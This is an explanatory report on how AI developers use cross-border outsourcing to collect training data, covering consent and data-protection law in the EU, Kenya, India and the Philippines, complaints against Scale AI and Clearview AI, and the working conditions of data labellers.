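# Jurisdictional arbitrage in AI training data collection and its effect on consent and labour protection

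## What is jurisdictional arbitrage in collecting training data?

Jurisdictional arbitrage is when a company places an activity, a legal entity or data in the country whose rules suit it best, while using the result elsewhere. AI developers have wide scope to do this when they collect training data, the material from which a model learns, because people in almost any country can produce it and it can be sent abroad in seconds.

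NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a case from Karur, a textile town in southern India. Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons in a factory there, and three times her job has included wearing a camera that films her hands for robot training. She says nobody explained this purpose to her. In the same town, the company Objectways collects this kind of footage and sells it to AI developers. Its chief executive lives in Arizona, and most of its clients for recordings of housework are in the United States. A robot trained on the footage can then be sold in other countries.

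Nearly every arrangement like this involves four parties. The data worker produces, labels, rates or checks data for pay. The vendor, here Objectways, is the outsourcing firm or online platform that hires or contracts the worker. The client orders the work and trains AI on the result. The bystander is recorded without having agreed to it, like the child who wanders through the kitchen during filming. The lawyer behind a suit over Meta's camera glasses also uses the word "bystander", and explained it to Fortune (2026) as "people just navigating their way normally through life".

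Real chains are often longer. Objectways uses subcontractors, including a firm in Andhra Pradesh with 2,000 contributors that supplies about a dozen larger data companies, according to *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026), an AFP report in Dawn. In a factory, the chain also includes the employer, who lets the cameras in and can tell workers to wear them.

The data comes in several kinds. Labels are descriptions that people attach to existing material. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (Tubaro, 2025) gives the example of speech recognition, where some workers record their voices and others transcribe the recordings and note the speaker's mood or the background noise. Human feedback means ratings, rankings and written answers that shape a model's behaviour. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes data workers on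 four continents whose main occupation was providing such feedback. User posts and recordings are material that people produce while using a product. Scraped works are texts and images that software copies from public web pages, sometimes by the billion. Performance capture records a face, voice or movement so that a machine can learn or reproduce it. Kirubakaran's footage is a closely related kind of first-person video that the industry calls "egocentric data".

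### Consent, copyright and labour law

A consent regime is the set of rules on when a company must ask for a person's consent, what counts as valid consent, and how the person can withdraw it. Even a strict regime does not always require consent. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, a company needs a lawful basis for using personal data, and consent is only one of six. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, lists a contract with the person and a legal obligation among the others. Where a company relies on consent, that consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

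In an opinion on AI models, the EDPB (2024) noted that the law does not rank these bases and leaves the company in charge of the data to identify the right one. It also explained how regulators should judge a developer that relies on "legitimate interest", which means weighing the developer's own purposes against the interests of the people concerned. A developer in Europe may therefore be able to train on someone's data lawfully without asking them. This complicates comparisons between countries, because a company that could have used another basis at home gains little by moving to a place with no consent rule.

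Permission to use a copyrighted image is separate from the consent of the person pictured, because it comes from the copyright holder, who is often someone else. The photographer of a wedding portrait may object to its use even if the couple agrees, and vice versa. Images on the web also involve the site's owner. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) audited CommonPool, a scraped dataset with 12.8 billion samples in its largest version, for signs of consent or refusal at both the image and website levels. It covered only English-language captions because the legal mechanisms of consent differ between jurisdictions.

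Labour protections, such as rules on minimum pay, safety and union rights, depend on the conditions someone works under rather than on consent, and workers generally cannot waive them. A person who agrees to work for half the minimum wage is still owed the other half. Whether these protections apply usually depends on employment status. Tubaro reports that formal employee status is uncommon in data work, and that most workers find their tasks through platforms that treat them as independent providers and dispute that labour law applies. A freelancer may therefore give valid consent to a recording but have no right to a minimum wage for the hours it takes, and an employer may film an employee who has full labour protection but never validly consented.

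### Moving the people, the company or the file

Moving the people usually means that the client or vendor hires in another country, where a different wage floor, safety inspector and labour court apply. GIZ's *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for the German development agency, describes AI companies' subcontracting networks as exploiting "jurisdictional arbitrage". Its strongest example comes from content moderation, the removal of harmful posts, which relies on many of the same vendors. After moderators in Kenya organised for better conditions, Meta shifted the work to Ghana and left more than 180 of them without recourse. This sequence suggests that the organising prompted the move, but does not prove it by itself.

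A company can move its legal entity to another jurisdiction without moving any employees or servers. A platform's terms of service name the company that the user has a contract with, and changing that company can change which regulator and which privacy law the user can turn to. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* gives the example of Facebook, which modified its terms to reduce the exposure of its user data to strict European privacy law. A start-up also chooses a jurisdiction when it registers. The founders of Build AI, which collects first-person video on a large scale, chose the US state of Delaware, but so many American start-ups register there that the choice is weak evidence of their motive.

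A company can move data, or the training run that uses it, to another country while the company and the people the data came from stay where they are. Footage from Meta's smart glasses went to Nairobi, where workers at the vendor Sama labelled it. The Decoder, summarising an investigation by two Swedish newspapers, reports that the material included nude scenes and banking information. Strangers under another country's law were watching the wearers' recordings. For copyrighted works, the attraction of moving is different, because training involves copying, and a developer may hope that the law of the place where the copying happens will decide whether it is allowed. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) describes a resulting worry about competition, which is that if one country requires permission for all training data, companies in places with looser copyright law can train on far more of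 it.

One contract can combine several of these moves. Sending the glasses footage to Nairobi changed the legal position of the wearers' data and also put the labelling under Kenyan labour law. These moves don't always succeed, since some laws, including the GDPR, can apply to a company because of where the people in its data are, even if the company is based elsewhere.

### Arbitrage or ordinary offshoring?

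Jurisdictional arbitrage is regulatory arbitrage that relies on a border. Victor Fleischer's *Regulatory Arbitrage*, whose abstract TaxProf Blog (2010) posted, applies the broader term to parties who exploit a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment, and Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, describes much the same gap, between economic substance and legal treatment. The activity stays the same and only its legal treatment changes. This can also happen within one country, as when Uber treats its drivers as non-employees. Moving work abroad is not always arbitrage. Companies sent data entry and call-centre work abroad long before they wanted training data, and much of that was simply trade.

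Critics of data work often conflate jurisdictional arbitrage with the classification of workers as independent contractors. Aguilar (2026), in *Addressing Regulatory Arbitrage in the AI Supply Chain*, blames the independent-contractor label for the pay gap between Kenyan and American workers on the same kind of task. But American platform workers are commonly contractors too, so the label cannot explain the gap, which must come from some difference between the two countries.

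A workable test is to ask where the saving comes from. Let W be the pay for an hour of recording in the client's own country and R the cost of obeying that country's rules in full. Let w and r be the same two costs in the country where the work goes, and let e be the share of r that vendors there really bear, from 0 (nobody enforces anything) to 1. The client then saves

(W − w) + (R − r) + (1 − e) × r

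on each hour. The opening term is the gap in pay, which mostly follows the cost of living. The middle one measures how much weaker the foreign rule is on paper, and the last one what the vendor saves because nobody enforces even that. If nearly all the saving lies in the pay gap, the arrangement is ordinary offshoring; the more of it that lies in the other two terms, the better the word arbitrage fits. Nobody outside the companies has the figures to fill this in, but a thought experiment gets most of the way: suppose the destination adopted the client's home rules tomorrow and enforced them. Would the work stay?

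Objectways would probably still hire Nagireddy Sriramyachandra if it had to follow European-style consent rules. She is 25, lives in Chennai, and films herself slicing mangoes with a phone strapped to her head, for a little over two dollars an hour. The rules would require the company to give her a full notice and a way to withdraw, which would cost little compared with the pay gap. Her case therefore looks like offshoring rather than jurisdictional arbitrage. She knows that the footage trains robots, and the income is a real gain to her: "Who else will give you 250 rupees an hour just for doing housework?" Low pay doesn't explain all of the trade. Objectways also pays Americans to film their housework, because a robot that has learned to grip India's steel plates may crush a ceramic one.

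In March and April 2026, a start-up called Egolab.AI, which Build AI bought at around that time, put head cameras on workers at two garment factories on the edge of Delhi for two weeks. It promised factory owners that workers "opt in voluntarily" and could withdraw at any time. But in an openDemocracy investigation that The Wire republished, 20 workers said that nobody had told them the purpose, that supervisors kept telling them to put the cameras back on, and that their compensation was a carton of mango drink. One tailor said he would have preferred not to wear the camera if he had known it was for training a robot. India passed a data protection act in 2023, but most of its provisions on consent take effect only in mid-2027.

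An enforced rule requiring free and informed consent would have stopped this collection or made it much more expensive, because Egolab would have had to tell the tailors the truth and probably pay them. A good part of the saving therefore came from the weaker rule, which makes this arbitrage under the test. The test considers the source of the saving and not the motive, so it would be met even if the founders chose India for other reasons, such as the large population, low wages and openness to new technology that NPR lists among the country's attractions.

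The definition is weak on pay. Wages are low partly because living costs are low and partly because the law holds wages down, through a low minimum wage or obstacles to unions, and nobody can cleanly separate the two. The line between a missing rule and an unenforced one can also shift. The OECD's *India Probes AI Data Collection Practices Amid Privacy Concerns* (2026) records that India's IT ministry opened an investigation into the consent practices of Human Archive, a Silicon Valley-backed company that puts camera headsets on Indian gig workers. The main consent provisions were not due to take effect for more than a year.

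Companies also film workers this way in rich countries with long-standing privacy laws. Fortune (2026) reports that the South Korean start-up RLWRLD records a banquet worker folding napkins at the Lotte Hotel Seoul and shop staff arranging food at Lawson stores in Japan. RLWRLD wants to capture these workers' skills and is willing to do so where wages are high.

### Falling standards or exported ones

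Some expect standards to fall when clients can choose among countries, though this is disputed. Arun (2024), in *Transnational AI and Corporate Imperialism*, argues that if one state legislates to protect data annotators, companies can move to another that permits what the first has banned. Governments that want the jobs can anticipate this and may hold back or loosen their rules. Participants in GIZ's African consultation feared that business-friendly bills in Kenya could undermine workers' protection for the sake of technology investment. Remote work adds to this pressure, because a labelling contract is far easier to relocate than a factory.

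Strict markets may instead export their standards, an outcome legal scholars call the Brussels effect. A client that wants to sell in Europe has to satisfy European law, and may find it cheaper to collect all its data on European terms than to keep two datasets and train two models. Governments elsewhere also copy strict laws. The African participants who worried about the Kenyan bills wanted the African Union to harmonise data protection along GDPR lines, although participants in Southeast Asia objected to importing templates from the Global North.

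Both stories assume that a company can respond to one rule in isolation. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* argues that this is constrained because laws come bundled with resources. A company that goes to a country for its lenient privacy law also gets that country's other laws and its resources. In Karur, those include the electricity supply, and Objectways runs its buildings there on large generators.

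Both expectations could also be right, but for different rules. Arun's mechanism requires only a client that can leave. Exporting standards requires someone in the strict market who can check compliance, which is easier for some rules than for others. A regulator can search a dataset for people who never agreed to be in it or for works whose owners refused, but can't learn from it what the people who labelled it earned.

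## Which country's data law applies, and can it be enforced abroad?

Each country decides how far its data protection law extends, so several laws can apply to one recording. A woman in Nairobi who reads sentences aloud for an American AI company has rights under Kenyan law, and under European law too if the company's Irish subsidiary buys the recording. It is harder to find a regulator who can make a company in San Francisco respect those rights.

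### Whom the GDPR binds

Article 3 of the GDPR sets the law's territorial scope. It distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. In data work, the client is usually the controller and the labelling firm is its processor. A vendor that films people on its own initiative and sells the footage is also a controller.

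Article 3(1) of the GDPR covers any controller or processor with an establishment in the EU, for whatever it does with personal data in the context of that establishment's activities, wherever the processing takes place. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2019) add that the nationality and location of the people in the data do not matter either, and give hypothetical examples. A French company that runs a car-sharing app only for customers in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia has to follow the GDPR, as does a Finnish institute that studies Sami people in Russia and hires a Canadian firm to process the data. Likewise, an AI developer in Helsinki that hired a vendor to record Kenyan speakers could save on wages by recording abroad, but would owe the speakers the same data rights as Finns.

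One employee or agent in the EU can be enough to count as an establishment if the arrangement is stable, but the processing must also relate to that person's work there. The Board gives the example of a Chinese online shop whose Berlin office runs its European marketing. The shop processes all its data in China, but the GDPR applies to the data connected with EU sales because the Berlin office helps make those sales profitable.

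The big American AI developers have EU offices that sell their models, but the European Data Protection Board gives limited support to the argument that the GDPR therefore covers the recordings used to train those models wherever they are made, including in Nairobi. The Board looks for an "inextricable link" between the processing and the EU office, and warns against extending the law to any presence with "even the remotest links" to the processing. Where it treats EU revenue as a sign that the law applies, it is referring to individuals in the EU, which excludes the Kenyan speakers. Their case would be much stronger if an Irish office had ordered the recordings itself.

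Sending data into the EU for labelling does not bring the client under the GDPR. In another of the Board's examples, a Mexican retailer hires a Spanish firm to process data about its Mexican customers. The Spanish firm must meet the GDPR's duties for processors, such as keeping the data secure, but the GDPR does not apply to the retailer. Likewise, an American developer with no other EU connection could send footage of workers in Indian factories to a labelling firm in Bulgaria without having to notify the workers or have a lawful basis under the GDPR.

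Article 3(2) of the GDPR applies to companies with no EU establishment when they process data about people who are in the EU, and the processing relates either to offering those people goods or services, free or paid, or to monitoring their behaviour there. It covers anyone who is in the EU at the time, whatever their citizenship. A website does not count as an offer just because Europeans can open it. The European Data Protection Board looks for signs of intent, such as prices in euros or advertising aimed at a member state. Monitoring can include tracking through cookies, cameras and wearable devices, but collecting someone's data online does not automatically qualify. Regulators have to consider the purpose, especially whether the company goes on to profile people.

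Paid data work fits awkwardly into these categories. In one of the Board's cases, a company in Monaco runs a payroll for staff living in France and Italy. The GDPR does not apply to the payroll, because paying staff is not offering them a service. A US company that buys a voice recording from a student in Vienna resembles the Monaco employer, since the student provides the service and the company pays for it. Unless the company also monitors the student, it can argue that the GDPR does not apply.

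### Kenya, India and the Philippines

Kenya's Data Protection Act 2019 is broader on paper. Section 4 covers companies established in Kenya that process data there, and companies abroad that process data about people located in Kenya. Companies abroad need not offer goods or services in Kenya or monitor people there to be covered, so a US client that holds voice recordings of people in Kenya falls under the act even if it has never sold anything in the country. The act requires safeguards before personal data leaves Kenya, and it also requires the person's consent if the data is sensitive, such as biometrics.

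Kenya's Data Commissioner can impose only small fines, of at most five million shillings (about 39,000 US dollars) or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is *lower*. The maximum under the GDPR is 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Kenyan courts can do more. In 2025 the High Court ordered the companies behind World, an iris-scanning project, to delete the biometric data they had collected in the country.

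India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 covers processing within India and, outside India, processing connected with offering goods or services to people there. Unlike the GDPR, it does not cover foreign companies that only monitor people from abroad. A foreign start-up that films workers in Delhi would fall under the act while it records them, because collecting data counts as processing. If the start-up then moves the footage abroad and offers no goods or services to people in India, it is doubtful that the act still applies.

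The government published the act's rules in November 2025 and set three starting dates. The definitions and the provisions that create the Data Protection Board of India took effect at once. Provisions on consent managers, registered intermediaries through which people can give and withdraw consent, followed in November 2026. The provisions on consent, notice, access, erasure, penalties and territorial scope start only in May 2027. Until then, India's older Information Technology Act applies, with 2011 rules that require written consent for sensitive data such as biometrics.

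Once the new act is fully in force, it will exempt much outsourced work. Section 17 lifts most duties when a firm based in India processes data about people outside India under a contract with someone outside India. The firm still has to keep the data reasonably secure, but it does not have to give notice or get consent, and people cannot demand that it show them their data or erase it. The act will cover Objectways's recordings of Indian housework, because the people filming themselves are in India. Footage of American kitchens will qualify for the exemption if an Indian team labels it under contract with an American client.

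There is a reasonable case for this exemption. A German whose voice recordings are sent to Bengaluru already has GDPR rights against the client, and a second set of consent rules would add costs but little protection. The case is weaker for people whose own country gives them few rights. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so an American whose kitchen footage is sent to Karur may have little protection in either country.

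The Philippines, another large outsourcing destination, has a similar exemption, but unlike India's, it depends on how the data was collected. Section 4 of the Data Privacy Act of 2012 exempts data about residents of foreign countries if the company that collected it followed those countries' laws, including their privacy laws. A vendor in Manila that labels unlawfully collected footage therefore cannot rely on the exemption. The implementing rules also require companies to keep exempt data secure.

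### Sending data out of the EU for labelling

Chapter V of the GDPR regulates exports of personal data, even when no file is copied. If a labeller at a Kenyan firm opens a recording stored on a server in Frankfurt, European regulators treat that as a transfer to Kenya.

The easiest basis for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data essentially as well as the EU does. American companies that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework have benefited from one since 2023. The Commission opened adequacy talks with Kenya in 2024. Where no such decision exists, the exporter usually signs standard contractual clauses with the recipient. These model terms, written by the Commission, hold the recipient to European standards, and the people whose data is transferred can enforce them. Since the Court of Justice's *Schrems II* judgment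 of 2020, the exporter must also check whether the destination's own law, particularly on state surveillance, would prevent the recipient from following the clauses.

A company does not normally need the speaker's permission to send data abroad, but its privacy notice must say that it does so. Regulators accept explicit consent as a basis for transfers only in exceptional cases, which do not include a standing labelling contract. Meta could therefore have footage from European wearers of its glasses labelled in Nairobi without asking them about the transfer, provided it had a lawful basis for using the footage, a processing contract with the vendor and valid data-transfer clauses. The clauses protect the people in the footage but do not cover the labeller's pay.

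The transfer rules also have a gap for data workers, because European regulators do not count it as a transfer when people send their own data straight to a foreign company. A student in Vienna who uploads recordings of her voice to a Californian server has no standard contractual clauses to rely on, and her protection depends entirely on whether Article 3(2) binds the company.

### Four recordings compared

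The table applies these rules to four cases. The client is an American AI developer with no office in the EU, unless the table mentions an Irish subsidiary.

| Recording | Data laws that apply | Who could enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor records a voice in Nairobi for the US client | Kenya's act, for both vendor and client | Kenya's Data Commissioner, easily against the vendor and with difficulty against the client |
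| The vendor makes the same recording for the client's Irish subsidiary | Kenya's act, and the GDPR under Article 3(1) | Ireland's Data Protection Commission against the subsidiary; Kenya's Data Commissioner against the vendor |
| The US client obtains a voice recording made in Vienna | The GDPR if the client offers the speaker a service or monitors them; doubtful if it simply buys the recording | Austria's data protection authority, which would struggle to collect a fine |
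| A vendor in Nairobi labels audio from a German user of the client's product | The GDPR for client and vendor; Kenya's act for the vendor | The German authorities against the client; Kenya's Data Commissioner against the vendor |

A speaker in Nairobi who records sentences for AI training does the same work whether an American company or its Irish subsidiary buys the recordings, but she can turn to a European regulator only if the subsidiary buys them. The corporate group chooses the buyer. However, the European Data Protection Board looks at who actually carries out the activity, so a contract in the American parent's name would not help the group much if staff in Dublin ran the project.

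Oddly, a labelling firm can owe more under European law when its client has no base in the EU. The Board considers that the GDPR binds the vendor directly if such a client targets people in the EU. In the German user's case, if the client were an EU company, the vendor in Nairobi would have to follow GDPR standards only because its contract required them.

### The complaints against Scale AI

Data workers in Europe are now testing whether the GDPR protects them from a platform with no EU base. Scale AI, a San Francisco company in which Meta holds 49%, runs Outlier, where freelancers write prompts and rank chatbot answers. On 27 October 2026 the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed two complaints against Scale AI in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Each complaint concerns one worker (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*).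 noyb puts Outlier's workforce at more than 900,000 and names Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the clients (*AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*).

The complaints allege that outside companies track the freelancers as they work. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) describes a Dutch worker's record of network traffic from 22 May, which showed connections to trackers from LinkedIn, Google, Fullstory and others. The French complaint alleges that Fullstory, a tool for analysing how people use websites, logged cursor movements and typing. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, gives a total of up to 19 trackers and adds that the Paris-based research collective DiPLab could turn the resulting file into a video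 replay of a whole work session.

The complaints also call Outlier's identity checks invasive and say that the company repeats them without explanation. Workers have to send identity documents and a video of their face to the verification firm Persona. According to noyb, four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and received no answer. The GDPR allows a company one month to reply, or three in complicated cases, so all of the requests were overdue by late October.

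Scale replied on 28 October that the allegations were "unfounded and inaccurate". It said it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent, and that it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential material and pay people accurately. It described screen recording on some projects as a separate tool that contributors switch on themselves. No regulator has ruled on the allegations.

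The company's documents rely mainly on legal grounds other than consent. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) gives "legitimate interest" in preventing fraud as the legal basis for identity checks. These checks include measurements of a worker's face, which the company may keep for up to two years after the worker last uses the platform. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports an August notice in which Scale states that it does not rely on GDPR consent for screen recording. Contributors who refuse recording cannot start or continue paid sessions on projects that require it.

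Legitimate interest can be a sound basis for ordinary fraud prevention, but Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of biometric data that identifies someone unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of them. Explicit consent is an exception, but it has to be freely given, and a worker who would lose paid work by refusing has a good argument that it was not. This looks like the strongest part of the complaints. Scale's best answer may be that its policy offers another way to verify identity, though only "under certain circumstances".

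Scale could argue that the GDPR does not apply to it, just as it does not apply to the Monaco employer's payroll, but its own account of Outlier makes that hard. The policy covers "the services that we offer to contributors", lists European legal bases for each use of data, and names a representative in Dublin. The GDPR requires such a representative only from companies without an EU establishment that fall under Article 3(2). The alleged keystroke logging would also be strong evidence of monitoring. The freelance model deprives workers of labour protection but helps them here, because a platform that insists it is not an employer finds it harder to claim that it offers its workers no service.

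The representative is a contact point and does not count as an EU establishment. A company with a main establishment in the EU answers mostly to one lead regulator, under the "one-stop shop". According to Rijo, the workers state in their complaints that Scale has no such establishment, so each complained to the authority in their own country. Four regulators can now investigate separately, and they don't have to reach the same result at the same time. Scale could therefore face several fines, but each authority would have to pursue a company whose offices and money are mostly elsewhere.

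### Clearview AI and fines on an absent company

Enforcing data law against a foreign company can go badly, as the case of Clearview AI shows. The New York company copied billions of photos from the web, turned the faces into searchable biometric data and sold the search tool to police forces. The European cases began when people asked Clearview what data it held on them. Fortune (2021) reported that privacy groups filed complaints based on those requests, and that Clearview replied that the requests contained only "publicly available information".

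Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview 20 million euros in 2022. France added 5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not shown that it was complying, and the Netherlands imposed 30.5 million in 2024. The fines total 95.7 million euros, and there is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of them. The company says that the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no place of business or customers in the EU, and it called the Dutch decision unenforceable.

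Foreign regulators may well be unable to collect fines from Clearview AI in the United States, because American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties. The UK's privacy regulator fined the company about £7.5 million in 2022 under the British version of the GDPR. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement and security bodies. In October 2025, after more than three years of dispute largely over jurisdiction, the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision, held that the law did cover Clearview's processing, and sent the case back for a ruling on the remaining issues.

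Regulators have started to consider action against Clearview's executives as well as the company. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it was examining whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where some breaches of data protection law are crimes. According to Digital Watch's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria over GDPR violations*, executives could face prison under that law and might risk arrest if they travelled to Europe. *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (Marchandon and Foo, 2025) quotes noyb's founder, Max Schrems, calling the company's power "extremely concerning". A prosecutor would still have to take up the case.

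People in the United States had more success using a state law. Illinois lets individuals sue companies that collect their biometric data without consent. In March 2025, a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gives members of a nationwide class action a 23% stake in Clearview, worth an estimated $52 million. The court had jurisdiction over Clearview, though the company had little cash. US federal regulators have also ordered other companies to delete models built on improperly obtained data.

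Scale recruits workers in Europe, so it has a reason to settle or comply that Clearview never had. A regulator could order it to stop processing European workers' data, which would close Outlier to them. But the order would also take paid work from the people who complained, and Scale could replace many of them with workers elsewhere, unless a project needs Dutch or Italian speakers.

### Requests for data as evidence about working conditions

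The unanswered requests to Outlier are part of a wider strategy of using data access requests to investigate working conditions. Platforms and outsourcing firms manage workers through data, so their files contain evidence about pay, pace and discipline that workers can rarely get any other way. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person can ask any controller for a copy of their personal data. The controller must normally provide it free, and the person need not give a reason. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed, in the case of a patient who suspected a dentist of malpractice, that this holds even when the person wants the data to prepare a legal claim. That year an Amsterdam appeal court also ordered Uber and Ola to tell drivers more about automated decisions that affected them.

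Data4Mods applies the method to content moderation. GIZ describes it as a joint project of Personaldata.io, a group that helps people use their data rights, and the African Content Moderators Union. Organisers first map which vendors work for which technology companies. Workers at Sama, TELUS International and Teleperformance then request their records, including productivity scores, accuracy rates and screen time. The project combines the replies in databases, where one worker's apparent poor performance can turn out to reflect a target that nobody meets. It uses the results to write guides for workers and recommendations for policymakers. The union has used the material to prepare legal challenges.

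Several laws besides the GDPR let people request access to their data, so GIZ is wrong to list as a limitation that such requests are "legitimised only in the GDPR". Section 26 of Kenya's Data Protection Act gives people a right of access, and the 2021 regulations require a free response within seven days, compared with a month under the GDPR. Ghana, where Meta's moderation work moved after the organising in Kenya, has had an access right since 2012, and a Philippine act from the same year also provides one. California's privacy law has let employees and contractors who live in the state make such requests since 2023.

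India's right of access will be narrower. From May 2027, people can request a summary of their data only from a company that processes it because they consented or volunteered it. The act also lets employers process data for employment purposes without consent, so an employed labeller in Karur may have no right to see her productivity scores.

The GDPR still has practical advantages, including heavier fines and court rulings that favour workers, and it may even cover some African moderators. Teleperformance has its headquarters in France, so Article 3(1) could cover a moderator in Africa if the parent company helps decide how the group monitors staff. Sama's head office is in San Francisco, so Kenyan law is the better tool against its Nairobi operation. A Kenyan request also has the advantage that the commissioner, the vendor and the worker are all in the same country.

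The European right of access may become weaker. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would allow companies to refuse access requests they consider abusive. The Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* reports that the lawyer Davinia Brennan sees this as one of the package's more practical simplifications. The Commission's draft treats requests made for purposes other than protecting one's data as abusive, so a company could refuse a worker who asks for her task logs to prove unpaid hours.

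## What does outsourcing change for the people who label data and rate answers?

AI developers almost never employ the people who label their data and rate answers, so a worker who obtains her task logs still has to find someone who owes her wages for the hours they record. Developers buy the work from outsourcing firms with offices and staff, or through online platforms that pass tasks to contractors. A worker's pay, security and legal rights depend on whether she works for a firm or through a platform.

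### The outsourcing firm

Sama is the best-documented outsourcing firm in the field. In 2025 it had more than 3,000 workers in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda, according to Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores companies on working conditions. Sama hires people on written contracts under the law of the country where they work. It sets their wages but has to pay them out of the rate agreed with the client, who usually also decides how accurate the work must be.

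A client can end hundreds of jobs at once by taking its business elsewhere, even though only the outsourcing firm can formally dismiss a worker. *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy* (Ahmad, 2026) describes how more than 1,000 Kenyan data workers became redundant after Meta ended its contract with Sama. Otieno (2026), in *How fragile Kenya's AI economy really is*, writes that contracts disappear within weeks when a customer of that size leaves. Otieno wants Kenya to withhold part of its tax break from any outsourcing firm that earns more than 60% of its income from one client.

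A firm can also cut staff without dismissing anyone. Fairwork found that Sama gave nobody a permanent contract, even after several years of service. When a fixed-term contract ran out, Sama could "bench" the worker, who waited without wages or benefits for a possible renewal. If Sama did not renew the contract, it paid no severance.

The outsourcing firm is legally the worker's employer, so it owes her wages, leave and a safe workplace. The client has no contract with her, and the Kenyan lawsuits against Meta are testing whether a court can hold the client responsible anyway. A Kenyan bill from 2024 would protect clients from such claims. GIZ treats the bill as law in *Fragmented Responsibility*, but Fairwork still described it as a draft in December 2025.

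Whether the client is liable matters because the vendor may go out of business. Sama announced in November 2026 that it was liquidating its assets and winding down, after litigation had put it in financial difficulty. Workers whose only claim is against Sama will have to collect from whatever assets are left.

### The online platform

On a platform such as Remotasks or Amazon Mechanical Turk, workers accept terms that define them as independent contractors. The platform or the client fixes a price for each task, which workers can accept or decline. Instead of dismissing workers, the platform can close their accounts or stop offering them tasks. Kenyans who worked for Remotasks, which belongs to Scale AI, said it would close their accounts before payday, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenyans who trained OpenAI models decry low pay, poor working conditions*. Remotasks left Kenya in March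 2024.

If a worker's classification as a contractor stands, nobody owes her a minimum wage, sick pay or notice. She can challenge it in court, but she may have to sue a company with no office in her country. The classification also keeps employee counts low. Surge AI, an American company that has supplied data to OpenAI, Google and Meta, had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024 and about 110 employees in 2025.

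Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) found in *Where does AI come from?* that clients choose between platforms and firms partly by the kind of work. Platforms suit jobs that need volume and variety, such as collecting recordings of many voices. Clients prefer a firm when the data is confidential or the work needs training and supervision. In one extreme case, some French shops used "smart" cameras that were supposed to detect shoplifting automatically, but people on the outskirts of Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar, were watching the footage. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues think that firms offer more secure contracts in such cases partly in return for discretion.

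Some outsourcing chains combine platforms and contractors. One French worker did work for an American technology company through a Chinese platform, checking whether a voice assistant had understood its users. The platform posted the job on a Japanese website and recruited through a Spanish subcontractor, while an Italian contractor managed the work from day to day. In GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), participants in the African consultation said that such layers make it hard for workers to tell who is responsible for their wages or complaints.

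### Evidence from workers

Between 2018 and 2022, Tubaro and colleagues collected 908 questionnaires from workers on a French platform and 294 from data workers in Madagascar, where they also interviewed 215 people and observed four companies. They collected another 2,428 questionnaires from workers in Spain and Latin America on two international platforms, with Venezuela as the main case.

- **France:** Platform workers had no employment contract and mostly worked at home without any contact with colleagues. Just over two thirds had another job, so the tasks were extra income.
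- **Madagascar:** Workers had contracts, offices and colleagues, and earned about as much as in other local outsourcing jobs. But the contracts were often short, payment often came late, and wages lagged behind inflation.
- **Venezuela:** Workers got the worst-paid tasks, such as solving captchas for between $0.50 and $1.50 per thousand. One platform limited Venezuelans to 10% of the tasks in its international projects, partly because of allegedly poor work. The researchers attribute the quality problems to unstable electricity, slow internet and old computers.

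The researchers argue that data workers are badly off because they stand outside the companies that profit from AI, whatever contract they have. The situation of the Malagasy workers is good evidence that an employment contract alone does not fix the problem. The study offers weaker evidence of how much of the disadvantage comes from outsourcing, since wages in Madagascar are low in most jobs. Its methods also differed between countries, and the researchers rule out strict comparison. Their fieldwork ended before ChatGPT created much of the demand for people to write and rank chatbot answers.

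For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) worked with the African Content Moderators Union to map 17 firms with operations in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, using company websites and workers' own knowledge. The firms' clients are mainly North American and European. The map is useful for locating the firms but not for judging their size, because it lists more than three million employees for one of them, Africashore, which cannot be right.

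The union also circulated a questionnaire, which 81 people answered. Of the 63 who answered about contract length, 15 had contracts of under three months and seven had no contract. Of 61 respondents, 27 had contracts for more than eight hours a day, but 38 of 62 said they actually worked more than eight hours. The sample leans towards people with grievances, because 67 of the 81 were out of work and the union had found them through its own network. Almost all were in Kenya, and only three had worked solely as labellers, while the rest had been content moderators. The researchers call the survey exploratory and do not claim it is statistically representative.

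The GIZ reports draw on 38 expert interviews and three online consultations, so they reflect the views of organisers and researchers more than those of ordinary workers. They are most useful on how the legal problem varies by region:

- In South Asia, participants worried most about platforms that call workers contractors, which excludes them from minimum wages and social security.
- In Southeast Asia, they complained that governments promote AI as a source of growth and leave labour conditions out of their plans.
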